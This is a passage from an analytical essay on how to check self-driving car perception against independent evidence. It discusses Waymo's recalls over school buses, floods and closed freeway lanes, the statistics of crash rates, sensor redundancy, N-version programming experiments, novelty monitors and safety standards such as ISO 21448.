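Fleet logs record how often ordinary situations occur and how people behave in them, so they are the natural source for fitted ranges. They also come from the same routes and sensors as the training data and are labelled under the same policy.

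Dashcam videos have less in common with the fleet's recordings. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) used such videos to reconstruct 4,244 drives through road work zones in 17 American cities. They tested planners trained on a million nuPlan scenes and gave them the positions of road users directly. The three purely learned planners scored between 17.7 and 32.7 out of 100. A planner with handwritten rules scored 53.0, and one that combined learning with rules scored 57.5. The scoring treated a lane as drivable only if the human driver had used it, and all the planners did better when Ghosh and colleagues relaxed this rule. Even so, the learned planners' low scores suggest that their fleet data had prepared them poorly for temporary lanes.

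Selecting usable scenes reintroduced some dependence on the simulator's assumptions. Ghosh and colleagues replayed each human drive and kept the scene for simulation only if the drive scored above 90. Every driver had finished the drive without an incident, so a low score could mean either that the reconstruction was faulty or that the work zone had sent traffic somewhere the map did not count as road. Only 2,201 scenes remained, and some of the discarded ones may have been among the most unusual.

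Records of human crashes don't depend on a fleet's cameras or annotators. A police report can describe a collision with a wheelchair user even if no dataset has a category for wheelchairs. These records also show mistakes by other people that an automated car has to handle, such as running a red light, but they are a poor source of mistakes that only a machine would make. If a human driver sees a woman pushing her wheelchair backwards and stops for her, there is no crash report, so a library built from crash reports would lack this situation, which every model in Treviranus's test failed.

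Expert lists can include situations that have never caused a crash or been recorded by a fleet's cameras. Bench2Drive's designers chose its 44 kinds of situation to test particular abilities. Like guide words, such a list depends on what its designers can imagine. It also doesn't show how often each situation occurs, so a system that passes 43 of the 44 could still fail in one that occurs every day.

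Combining these sources helps to the extent that they omit different things. A motorcycle riding between lanes may be missing from a fleet's logs because the fleet drives where the practice is rare, yet appear in crash records from another country. The overlap between libraries gives a rough estimate of how many cases they all lack, as it does with two experts' lists of hazards, but the estimate is probably too low. Road users whom no camera, police officer or expert singled out would be absent from every library.

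## Evidence from driverless vehicles in service

Public driverless service is the only test whose cases the developer does not put together, so it can include road users that every scenario library omits. The standard for what the car should have done can also come from traffic law instead of a labelling policy. The developer still has some control because it chooses where and when its cars drive. For example, Waymo used freeways in only five of its 13 service areas until November 2026, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

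Three failures of Waymo's driverless taxis in 2025 and 2026 are publicly documented, and nobody died in any of them. Much of the documentation is in recall reports, which Waymo writes and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, publishes. A recall of driving software usually means updating the software or restricting where the cars may go.

### Stopped school buses

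On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation because of a single media report. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA investigators noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. By November 24, the school district in Austin, Texas, had listed 19 such incidents. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA's Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at school times, as the district had demanded.

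Waymo gives its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars follow a rule against holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. After what it called successful validation, it updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17.

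The violations continued, and Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026, STN Online). The article mentions five violations between November 5 and 20, but some of those cars may still have been running the old software. It also describes an early December test for which the district provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars.

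In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents* (2026) adds that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential and that opening such a query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is some evidence of improvement, but a citation requires someone to notice and report the violation, and schools were closed for the summer during part of that time.

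*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a later incident. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

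Those five vehicles show the value of a standard from outside the data. A test that compared the car with surrounding traffic could have rated its behavior as normal. Texas law requires drivers to remain stopped even when others drive on, and the bus's cameras recorded every vehicle that failed to do so.

### A flooded road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. TNW (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that nobody was hurt. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

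The report dates from early May and describes only this event, so it doesn't show whether the failure recurred. While Waymo developed a final remedy, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. These restrictions reduce the danger, but they also mean the cars meet fewer floods. A period without further events would therefore be evidence that the restrictions work, but not that the cars have learned to stop.

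### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. The first failures were in Phoenix, one on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to identify closures.

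On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Freeway service began to resume on June 25.

Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight more times. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. The next day, another briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

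California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide and filed a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. Waymo still had no final remedy at the end of November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn events.

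The failure came back after three attempts to deal with it, in April, June and November. The attempts did not all address the same problem, and recognizing a closed ramp in Phoenix does little to help a vehicle handle a row of cones in the next lane.

### Seeing, judging and acting

The published explanations make it possible to sort the events, at least roughly, by where the failure arose.

| Event | Did the car perceive the situation? | What went wrong |
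|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | It misjudged whether it was in the way, and the wrong driving rule took priority |
| School bus, January 12, 2026 | Probably, but it was unsure about the signals | A remote worker gave the wrong answer |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Yes | It slowed down instead of stopping |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | No | It did not recognize the signs |
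| Lane closures in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Unclear | It missed the zone, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both |
| Lane closures, October and November 2026 | Unclear | Waymo has not published a detailed cause |

Only the Phoenix closures are clearly failures of perception. A better detector would not have helped with the flood, because the car had already detected the water. These cases are therefore weaker evidence about circular perception tests than one might infer from the number of recalls. Another recall, which Waymo filed together with the second freeway recall, may be closer to a perception problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

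All three situations had been foreseen. The law covers stopped school buses, Waymo's software already had a response to floodwater, and road authorities had planned the Phoenix closures. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026) describes construction zones as a daily feature of American freeways. Testing for these situations seems to have been inadequate, and by October 2026 Waymo had already recalled its cars once for the same kind of failure.

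In the school bus case, however, Waymo's engineers knew that cars must wait for a stopped bus and shouldn't hold up a moving one. They may not have expected a new way of predicting traffic to make the two rules conflict. A test that required the car to wait until the stop arm folded back would have covered this, if the simulated bus also triggered the mistaken prediction. Waymo has not said whether it ran such a test before the September release. If it did and the car passed, the simulated buses must have differed from real ones in some way that mattered, which would be evidence of a shared source. If it ran no such test, that would be an ordinary gap in coverage.

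In the January incident, the worker's answer served the same purpose as a reference label, and it was wrong. If a developer saved such answers as both training and test labels, a detector could learn the mistake and score well for repeating it. The NTSB's account does not cover whether Waymo uses the answers this way.

### How 82% fewer injury crashes can hide a blind spot

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company did the analysis itself, but the difference is large and the distance is long enough to include a great deal of ordinary city driving.

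Waymo has also answered questions about school buses with crash rates, telling an Austin television station that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo is asking people to ignore an avoidable danger to children when it answers this way.

Both the good overall rate and the specific danger can be real. Divide driving into situations, and let wₖ be the share of human drivers' injury crashes that happen in situation k. Let Rₖ be the driverless cars' crash rate in that situation divided by the human rate. If both groups meet the same mix of situations, the overall ratio is

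R = Σ wₖRₖ

An 82% reduction means R = 0.18. Suppose that over a certain distance human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes, five of them in some rare situation, and driverless cars would have 180. If the driverless cars are ten times as dangerous as human drivers in the rare situation, they have 50 crashes there and 130 everywhere else, and their overall rate is still 82% lower.

Because no term in the sum can be negative, the formula also implies that Rₖ cannot exceed 0.18/wₖ. For a situation that accounts for half of all human injury crashes, the limit is 0.36, so the driverless cars must have at least 64% fewer crashes there than people do. For one that accounts for 0.5%, the limit is 36, so the overall rate alone cannot rule out that the cars are 36 times as dangerous as people in that situation. The overall rate is therefore strong evidence about common situations but very weak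 evidence about rare ones. Similarly, a detector can miss every child and still find 99% of the labelled pedestrians.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behavior that doesn't lead to a crash. Waymo's analysis covers the months of the first school bus violations, the flood and the spring freeway closures, but the recall reports describe no injuries from any of these events. Judging by those reports, the analysis included the miles driven during the events but no crashes from them.

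A run of violations without injury can also occur when each one carries a considerable risk. If each of the 24 violations that Austin had counted by mid-January had the same independent chance p of injuring someone, the probability of no injuries would be (1 − p)²⁴, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 12%. The true risk is probably far lower, since the cars can still detect and avoid a child while passing a bus, as Waymo stressed to NHTSA, but 24 passes are too few to establish this, even if none caused an injury.

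A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis may reasonably give more weight to the overall rate than to a car entering a closed lane without hurting anyone. But an engineer can learn almost nothing from that rate about whether the cars recognize closed lanes.

### Events that nobody reports

Field evidence, like the count of surprises in a fleet's logs, depends on someone noticing the event. Violations around school buses in Austin are easy to notice because the buses carry cameras, the school district has a strong reason to check the images, and an extended stop arm makes the violation obvious. Even so, the school bus investigation began with one report and grew to include dozens of incidents, so the first count of a failure can be far below the true number. Public counts from two cities can't be compared unless people in both look equally hard for failures.

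Causes are even harder to find than events. Waymo left the recall form's cause field empty in its reports on school buses, floods and the first freeway closures, although it gave partial explanations elsewhere on the form. For the Bay Area closures, it told NHTSA that the cars had prioritized avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the zone. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the seven cars had a perception failure, or whether examples were missing from the training data, the test data or both.

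After a failure, a developer can add recordings of it to the training data and build new test scenarios from them. The same failure then helps both define and check the behavior, so the next version may pass a test with cones arranged as they were on May 18 while a different arrangement remains untested. Only further service on roads that the developer did not select can provide a new independent check, and both the flood restrictions and the freeway pause take the cars off the roads where that check would happen.

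Even with the cars on the road, a period without failures after a repair may not mean that the repair worked. The cars entered closed lanes eight times in the 37 days up to November 6, or once every 4.6 days on average. If the update on that day had changed nothing and entries occurred independently, there would still have been a 22% chance of a week without one. That chance would fall below 5% after about two weeks, or longer if entries come in clusters, as they did on May 18.

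Rivers's counts for the second recall start on October 1, more than three months after freeway service resumed. If there were no entries over the summer, the June repair would have seemed to work until autumn. The number of construction zones the cars passed in each period would help show whether the repair worked for a while or the cars just met fewer closures, but Waymo has not published that number with the recalls.

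## Methods and standards that make the check more independent

Public service provides an independent check only once the cars are on the road. Before then, developers can make their own tests more independent by removing something that training and test data share, such as the annotators or the sensors. Each method leaves other shared sources in place.

### Hidden and separately collected test data

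In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), engineers at the car parts supplier Bosch, list poor separation of training and test data among the safety concerns about neural networks. They mention similar images and repeated locations. They also note that good labelled data are expensive, so developers use one test set many times and keep training a network until it meets its target on that set.

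An outside team can prevent this tuning by keeping the test set private and reporting only an occasional score. Suppose 100 versions of a detector all have a true error rate of 5%, and the developers score them on the same 10,000 independent examples. Each score has a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best one will show an error rate of about 4.45% by luck, but would score about 5% on a new hidden test set. Real versions make similar errors, so the effect is usually smaller. On ImageNet, for example, years of testing on the same images hardly changed how models ranked.

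A hidden test set can still have the same origin as the training data. Two datasets are disjoint if no recording appears in both. They have independent origins if different people collected them in different places, with different equipment and their own labelling rules. A developer who divides 1,000 drives into 800 for training and 200 for testing gets disjoint sets with one origin. Hiring a second company to record in other cities makes the origins more independent, but if both companies use the same labelling manual, any road users it omits will be unlabelled in both datasets.

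Separate labelling rules also make the score harder to interpret. The relabelling of KITTI showed that a score can fall sharply partly because two groups of annotators draw boxes and separate classes differently. Someone has to review the disagreements and decide which answer matches the intended behavior. This takes time, but it also helps developers find errors in their labels.

Willers and colleagues recommend planning data collection in two steps. Engineers first list the factors that matter, such as weather, road types, objects and small differences in how sensors are mounted, and check how often each occurs in the data. They then look for gaps in the raw data, for instance by using a neural network to compress each image into a few numbers and finding which combinations are rare. The second step can reveal gaps that the list does not cover. But the network learns its compression from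 existing recordings, so it may be unable to represent a kind of road user that none of them contain.

### Requirements for a pedestrian crossing

Developers can also write down part of the intended behavior. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) does this for a car that drives in daylight on British roads and has to stop if a pedestrian is using a crossing. The paper derives 17 requirements for the detector and its data from this rule. When the car is 50 metres away, the detector must identify everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it. It may miss a person in at most one frame in five, and it must report each person's position to within 50 centimetres.

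Readers can check such numbers. Gauerhof and colleagues chose 50 metres because a car travelling at 60 km/h would need about that distance to stop comfortably, slowing by 20 km/h each second. But at that rate the car stops in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, which takes only 25 metres. The other 25 metres might allow for reaction time, or the figure might be a mistake. It would be much harder for a reader to raise this question if the distance were only implicit in thousands of labelled images.

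Gauerhof and colleagues then compared their requirements with JAAD, a public set of videos of pedestrians recorded in North America and Eastern Europe. The cameras' resolution and position were suitable, but the videos showed no British crossings, fog, running pedestrians, umbrellas or waterproof jackets. Most pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. The videos also lacked people with disabilities and people with different skin colors.

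The requirement that exposed the last two gaps specifies pedestrians "of a type that may use crossings on UK roads". It describes the street rather than the dataset, so people can compare the data with what they know about who crosses roads. But it does not mention disability, which other reviewers might not have thought of. Several other requirements specify only a "sufficient range" of pedestrians, distances or weather, so whoever does the checking decides what is sufficient.

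Written requirements can reveal gaps in a dataset without filling them. Gauerhof and colleagues trained a detector on JAAD and scored it against JAAD's labels. Averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, it missed 29% of pedestrians taller than 50 pixels and 47% of those between 50 and 75 pixels. Neither figure covers people the videos don't show. One requirement is that all pedestrians be labeled correctly, but Gauerhof and colleagues found no account of how JAAD's makers had checked their labels. Written requirements therefore reduce the dataset's role as a specification, but a score on it still depends on its labels.

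### What people can still recognize

People who have never read the labelling manual can provide another standard. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) start from the rule that if a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the software's either. They used the CV-HAZOP list to help select the eight changes they tested, including frost, blur and different brightness.

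To compare these changes, they measured how much each one degraded an image:

Δ = 1 − VIF

VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original image's information remains visible. Hu and colleagues set Δ, their measure of visual change, to 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image. About 2,000 people then saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one showed a car. For each kind of change, the researchers found the value of Δ at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. For frost on ImageNet photographs, that value was 0.84.

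Up to the limit, the software must be as accurate on changed images as on the originals. It must also give the same answer for a changed image as for its original, up to a limit that the researchers estimated separately. The second requirement needs no labels, because it compares the software's answers only with each other.

The developer has to show that a network meets the requirement. When Hu and colleagues added noise to images, the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard network, fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true drop could have been as large as about 1.5 points, so the network failed the requirement.

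These tests do not rely on the developers' own idea of how much frost or blur is acceptable, but they also do not check whether the answer for the original image was right. In one of the paper's illustrations, a network recognizes one car in three both before and after the image is altered, and so meets the accuracy requirement. A detector that ignores wheelchair users in both clear and frosty images would likewise be consistent. Hu and colleagues collected people's answers for the original images, and developers could compare these with the stored labels to look for errors. But the participants only answered whether there was a car, so the researchers had still chosen the category.

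The limits also depend on the images. For the small, low-resolution pictures in another collection, CIFAR-10, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A manufacturer would therefore have to repeat the experiment with its own road images. This would take little time compared with labelling a training set, because 5,000 answers at a fifth of a second per image take about 17 minutes of viewing time.

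### A second sensor channel

Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving systems, uses two redundant channels to make its perception more reliable and easier to test. One uses only cameras, and the other only radar and lidar. Each has to detect all relevant road users by itself. Mobileye argues that separating the sensors makes the channels more independent, so that the probability of both missing a critical object is the product of each channel's probability of missing it.

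According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, a system that merges the sensor data early would need hundreds of millions of hours of validation data after every software update, while separate channels need only tens of thousands. The difference comes from multiplying the two channels' hours, since 10,000 times 10,000 is 100 million.

If each channel misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters and the misses are independent, both channels miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. But if 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that makes both channels miss, these shared misses alone occur once in a million encounters (0.01 × 1/10,000). Independent misses add only about one more in 100 million. The pair then misses a pedestrian about 100 times less often than a single channel, but about 100 times more often than if all misses were independent. About 99% of the pair's misses come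 from the common cause, so reducing the other misses would barely help.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated …*, give the general formula. If both channels have a miss rate p and their misses have a correlation ρ, the probability that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.01, the result is again about one in a million. The second term is larger than the first unless ρ is about 0.0001 or less.

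Developers would also have to prove that the correlation is that low. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that a system misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100 million takes about 300 million independent encounters without a miss. If testers can assume that the channels fail independently, about 37,000 encounters per channel are enough. But Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as the direct test, in this case at least 270 million encounters.

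In their experiments, networks trained in the ordinary way had much higher correlations. Two networks that learned handwritten letters from the same images had an error correlation of 0.71. Giving each network different images reduced it to 0.58, while changing the network design made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10 the correlation fell from about 0.74 to 0.65. The researchers split one dataset to get the different images, so the two training sets shared no images but had the same origin. Special training methods could reduce the average correlation to zero, but they also made the individual networks less accurate. When five networks saw three-dimensional digits from different angles, a crude stand-in for different sensors, the average correlation was about 0.25. The networks were small and the tasks simple, so the figures do not apply to cameras and lidar.

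The nuScenes data are closer to the real case. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes and recorded which labelled objects each one found. The camera detector missed 57.9% of the pedestrians and the lidar detector missed 50.8%. If the misses were independent, neither detector would have found 29.4% of the pedestrians, but the observed figure was 37.1%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between the misses.

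The miss rates are so high partly because a detection counted only if its box, seen from above, overlapped the labelled box enough, which is a strict test for something as narrow as a person. Distance explains some of the correlation, since someone far away appears small in a camera image and reflects few laser pulses. But even among objects within 10 metres, both detectors missed 5.2%, compared with 2.9% if the misses had been independent. If the correlation of 0.31 also applied to two channels that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, both would miss the same person about once in 32,000 encounters. Better detectors might have a lower correlation, or a higher one if they missed only the hardest cases.

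Both detectors were trained on nuScenes labels, and the comparison covers only labelled objects, so it provides no evidence about wheelchair users, whom the nuScenes detection task leaves out. Using different sensors removes the weaknesses of a single sensor type, but it does not correct a labelling policy that both detectors share.

Mobileye considers perception errors easy to define because the ground truth is clear. It argues that "two humans will provide the same answer" about whether a car is ahead. This is true of a car in plain view, but less true of the construction workers about whom annotators disagreed in the interviews by Saeeda and colleagues. Two people can also agree that someone in a wheelchair is on the road even though the labelling policy excludes that person from "pedestrian".

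Mobileye also uses different methods within each channel. For example, it detects vehicles both by recognizing their appearance and by triangulation, which calculates an object's position from several camera views. Triangulation can detect an obstacle without having a category for it. A channel that relies on geometry is therefore more independent of the labels than a second network trained on the same categories with another sensor.

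Faults in shared hardware or software can defeat both kinds of diversity. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), frozen or delayed data can corrupt the result before a system combines its sensors' data. Errors in the sensors' relative positions can also cause the system to misplace objects while each sensor appears healthy.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

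In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The hope is that separate teams will make different mistakes. Software engineers tested this independence assumption long before neural networks became common.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from the same specification, which researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss their work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment.

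Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

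Some mistakes recurred because part of the problem was hard. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. According to Knight and Leveson, the specification caused neither mistake. Programs from different universities also shared failures, so the students had not simply picked up the same errors from their teachers.

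The researchers acknowledge that the reference program could share a fault with all the others, which no test could reveal. Any such fault would only strengthen their conclusion. An error in the common specification would also have gone undetected, because every program, including the reference program, was written to meet that specification.

The experiment used students and a fairly short program, and supporters of N-version programming criticized it. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally made the limited claim that several versions may still improve reliability, but by less than the independence assumption predicts. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot justify the assumption for software that must almost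 never fail, which agrees with the later calculation by Gottschalk and colleagues.

The experiment suggests that hiring two teams to annotate perception data removes fewer errors than one might hope. Both teams may miss the same dark figure between parked cars because the image is difficult, even if they have separate instructions and never meet.

### Monitors for unfamiliar input

Developers cannot test every input, so they can add a monitor that raises an alarm when the car encounters something unlike the training data. A network's own confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. Willers and colleagues explain that common types of network tend to be overconfident and can report arbitrarily high confidence for inputs far from their training data. A separate monitor can instead compare the network's internal activity with the patterns that the training data produced.

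Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose such a monitor as the last filter, after developers have extended the test set to find weaknesses. Inputs that pass the monitor but still lead to errors would indicate how much risk remains. However, developers need correct answers from another source to count these errors.

Monitors can help with inputs that are missing from the training data, but not with inputs that are labelled incorrectly, because they usually use that data to define what is familiar. A monitor may respond to an elephant on the road if no recording contained one. But if people in wheelchairs appear unlabelled in thousands of training images, they count as familiar, and the monitor is unlikely to raise an alarm.

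The alarms are also hard to use because new inputs are rare. Suppose ten in a million inputs are new, and the monitor detects nine of them but also raises a false alarm for one in a thousand familiar inputs. It will raise about 1,009 alarms, of which nine are correct. A car can't brake for every alarm, but it could save the recordings for people to review. That would make the monitor more useful for collecting data than for preventing accidents.

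*Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* describes a related failure in measurements that change over time, such as sensor signals. A system's behavior changes, but the overall distribution of its measurements stays the same. On eight benchmarks with such changes, existing monitors performed much worse than their published results suggested. Some earlier evaluations were also circular, because they used the correct answers to turn missed alarms into successes or chose the alarm threshold on the test data. With both advantages, even untrained methods could match the leading monitors.

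The paper's own method did better by working out the rules that govern a system's behavior and checking whether new data follow them. The experiments did not involve images, but a perception system can use a similar check. If a detected pedestrian disappears in the middle of the road for two frames, the output violates a rule about how people move, whether or not the images look familiar. Tesla's engineers found their problem with partly hidden stop signs in a similar way, from flickering detection boxes. This check works only if the network detects the object at least some of the time.

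### What the standards require

The current edition of ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by the limits of a driving function rather than by broken parts. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. As Abrecht and colleagues explain, clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in service to check the estimate of that risk and to find new risks as the world changes. According to Sahu and Carlan, the standard also requires datasets that closely approximate the real world but gives no practical guidance on collecting them.

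ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the loss of performance in situations missing from the training data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe existing standards as high-level guidance and propose turning the dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800 into measurable requirements that developers can each trace to a safety goal. Their proposal would help an auditor find a missing condition, but a developer can reach a target such as "20% night driving" with more recordings from the same cars and annotators.

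The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* requires test data that does not overlap with the data used for learning and that sufficiently covers the operating conditions. The university's more detailed AMLAS method separates the data used to build and internally test a model from a verification set, which the model's developers should not use.

Using separate files for training and testing is a weak safeguard on its own. The official nuScenes split does this, yet most of its test samples for online mapping come from streets in the training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency set a higher standard in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It treats two datasets as independent if they share no data and also have a certain level of statistical independence. Two recordings of the same street would be harder to call independent under this definition. But even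 statistically independent datasets can contain the same labeling errors.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence, and an independent assessment of that case. It also requires indicators that can show during service that an assumption was wrong. Testing on data that exclude wheelchair users would not reveal the omission, but an assessor could find it if they think to ask about it.

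### How companies specify their data

Interviews with engineers suggest that many companies are not ready to meet detailed requirements for data. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) reports on seven group interviews with 19 people and a workshop with 25. The participants had no consistent way to measure how varied their data were, and they described unclear collection processes. They also needed to select data in repeated rounds because they couldn't specify everything at the start. Carmakers and suppliers had no settled way to agree on measures of annotation quality.

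The participants came from a fairly narrow circle. Habibullah and colleagues (2023) recruited interviewees for a companion study, *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through personal contacts, who then suggested others. Saeeda and colleagues (2025) nevertheless report a similar pattern from their interviews, with people mostly writing labelling rules while the data came in. A second team can hardly interpret the intended behavior independently if the first team has not settled what that behavior is.

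### The cost of independent data

Proving a very low failure rate with independent test data is expensive. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated what it would take to show directly that a perception system meets a safety target stricter than the fatal accident rate of human drivers. Even under their most favourable assumptions, testers would need 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

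Finding a common omission in a labelling policy is far cheaper than finding a rare one. If an omission makes the policy give the wrong answer for 1% of images, a random sample of 300 independent images has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that labelling costs between €0.775 and €22.50 per image, so the sample would cost at most €6,750, not counting the recording. An omission that affects one image in 10,000 would require about 30,000 images for the same chance, and labelling them would cost up to €675,000. A small independent sample can therefore reveal a serious mistake in the labelling policy, even though it can't prove that a system is safe.

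But someone still has to choose where the sample comes from and what the new annotators look for. Gauerhof and colleagues thought of umbrellas because they had the British climate in mind. Drawing routes and times at random removes some of this choice, but someone still has to pick the cities. People who use wheelchairs or work on roads would probably write different instructions for the annotators than a perception engineer would. Asking them would make the test more independent in a way that adding a second team of engineers could not, although they too can only describe situations they know or can imagine.

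The table summarizes which shared source each method removes and how an error could still escape it.

| Method | Shared source it removes | How an error can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test set | Developers' knowledge of the test examples | The same project collected and labelled the data |
| Separate collection and labelling | Places, vehicles and collectors; also the labelling policy if the instructions are new | Both teams overlook the same thing |
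| Written partial requirements | The dataset as the only definition of intended behavior | The authors left something out or used a vague term such as "sufficient" |
| Requirements based on human performance | Developers' own idea of how much image distortion is acceptable | The answer for the original image was already wrong |
| Second sensor channel | The weaknesses of one type of sensor | Both channels learned from the same labels, or the situation is hard for both |
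| Monitor for unfamiliar input | The assumption that every input resembles the training data | The input looks familiar but had the wrong label in training |
| Monitoring in service | The test designers' choice of situations | Nobody notices or reports the event |
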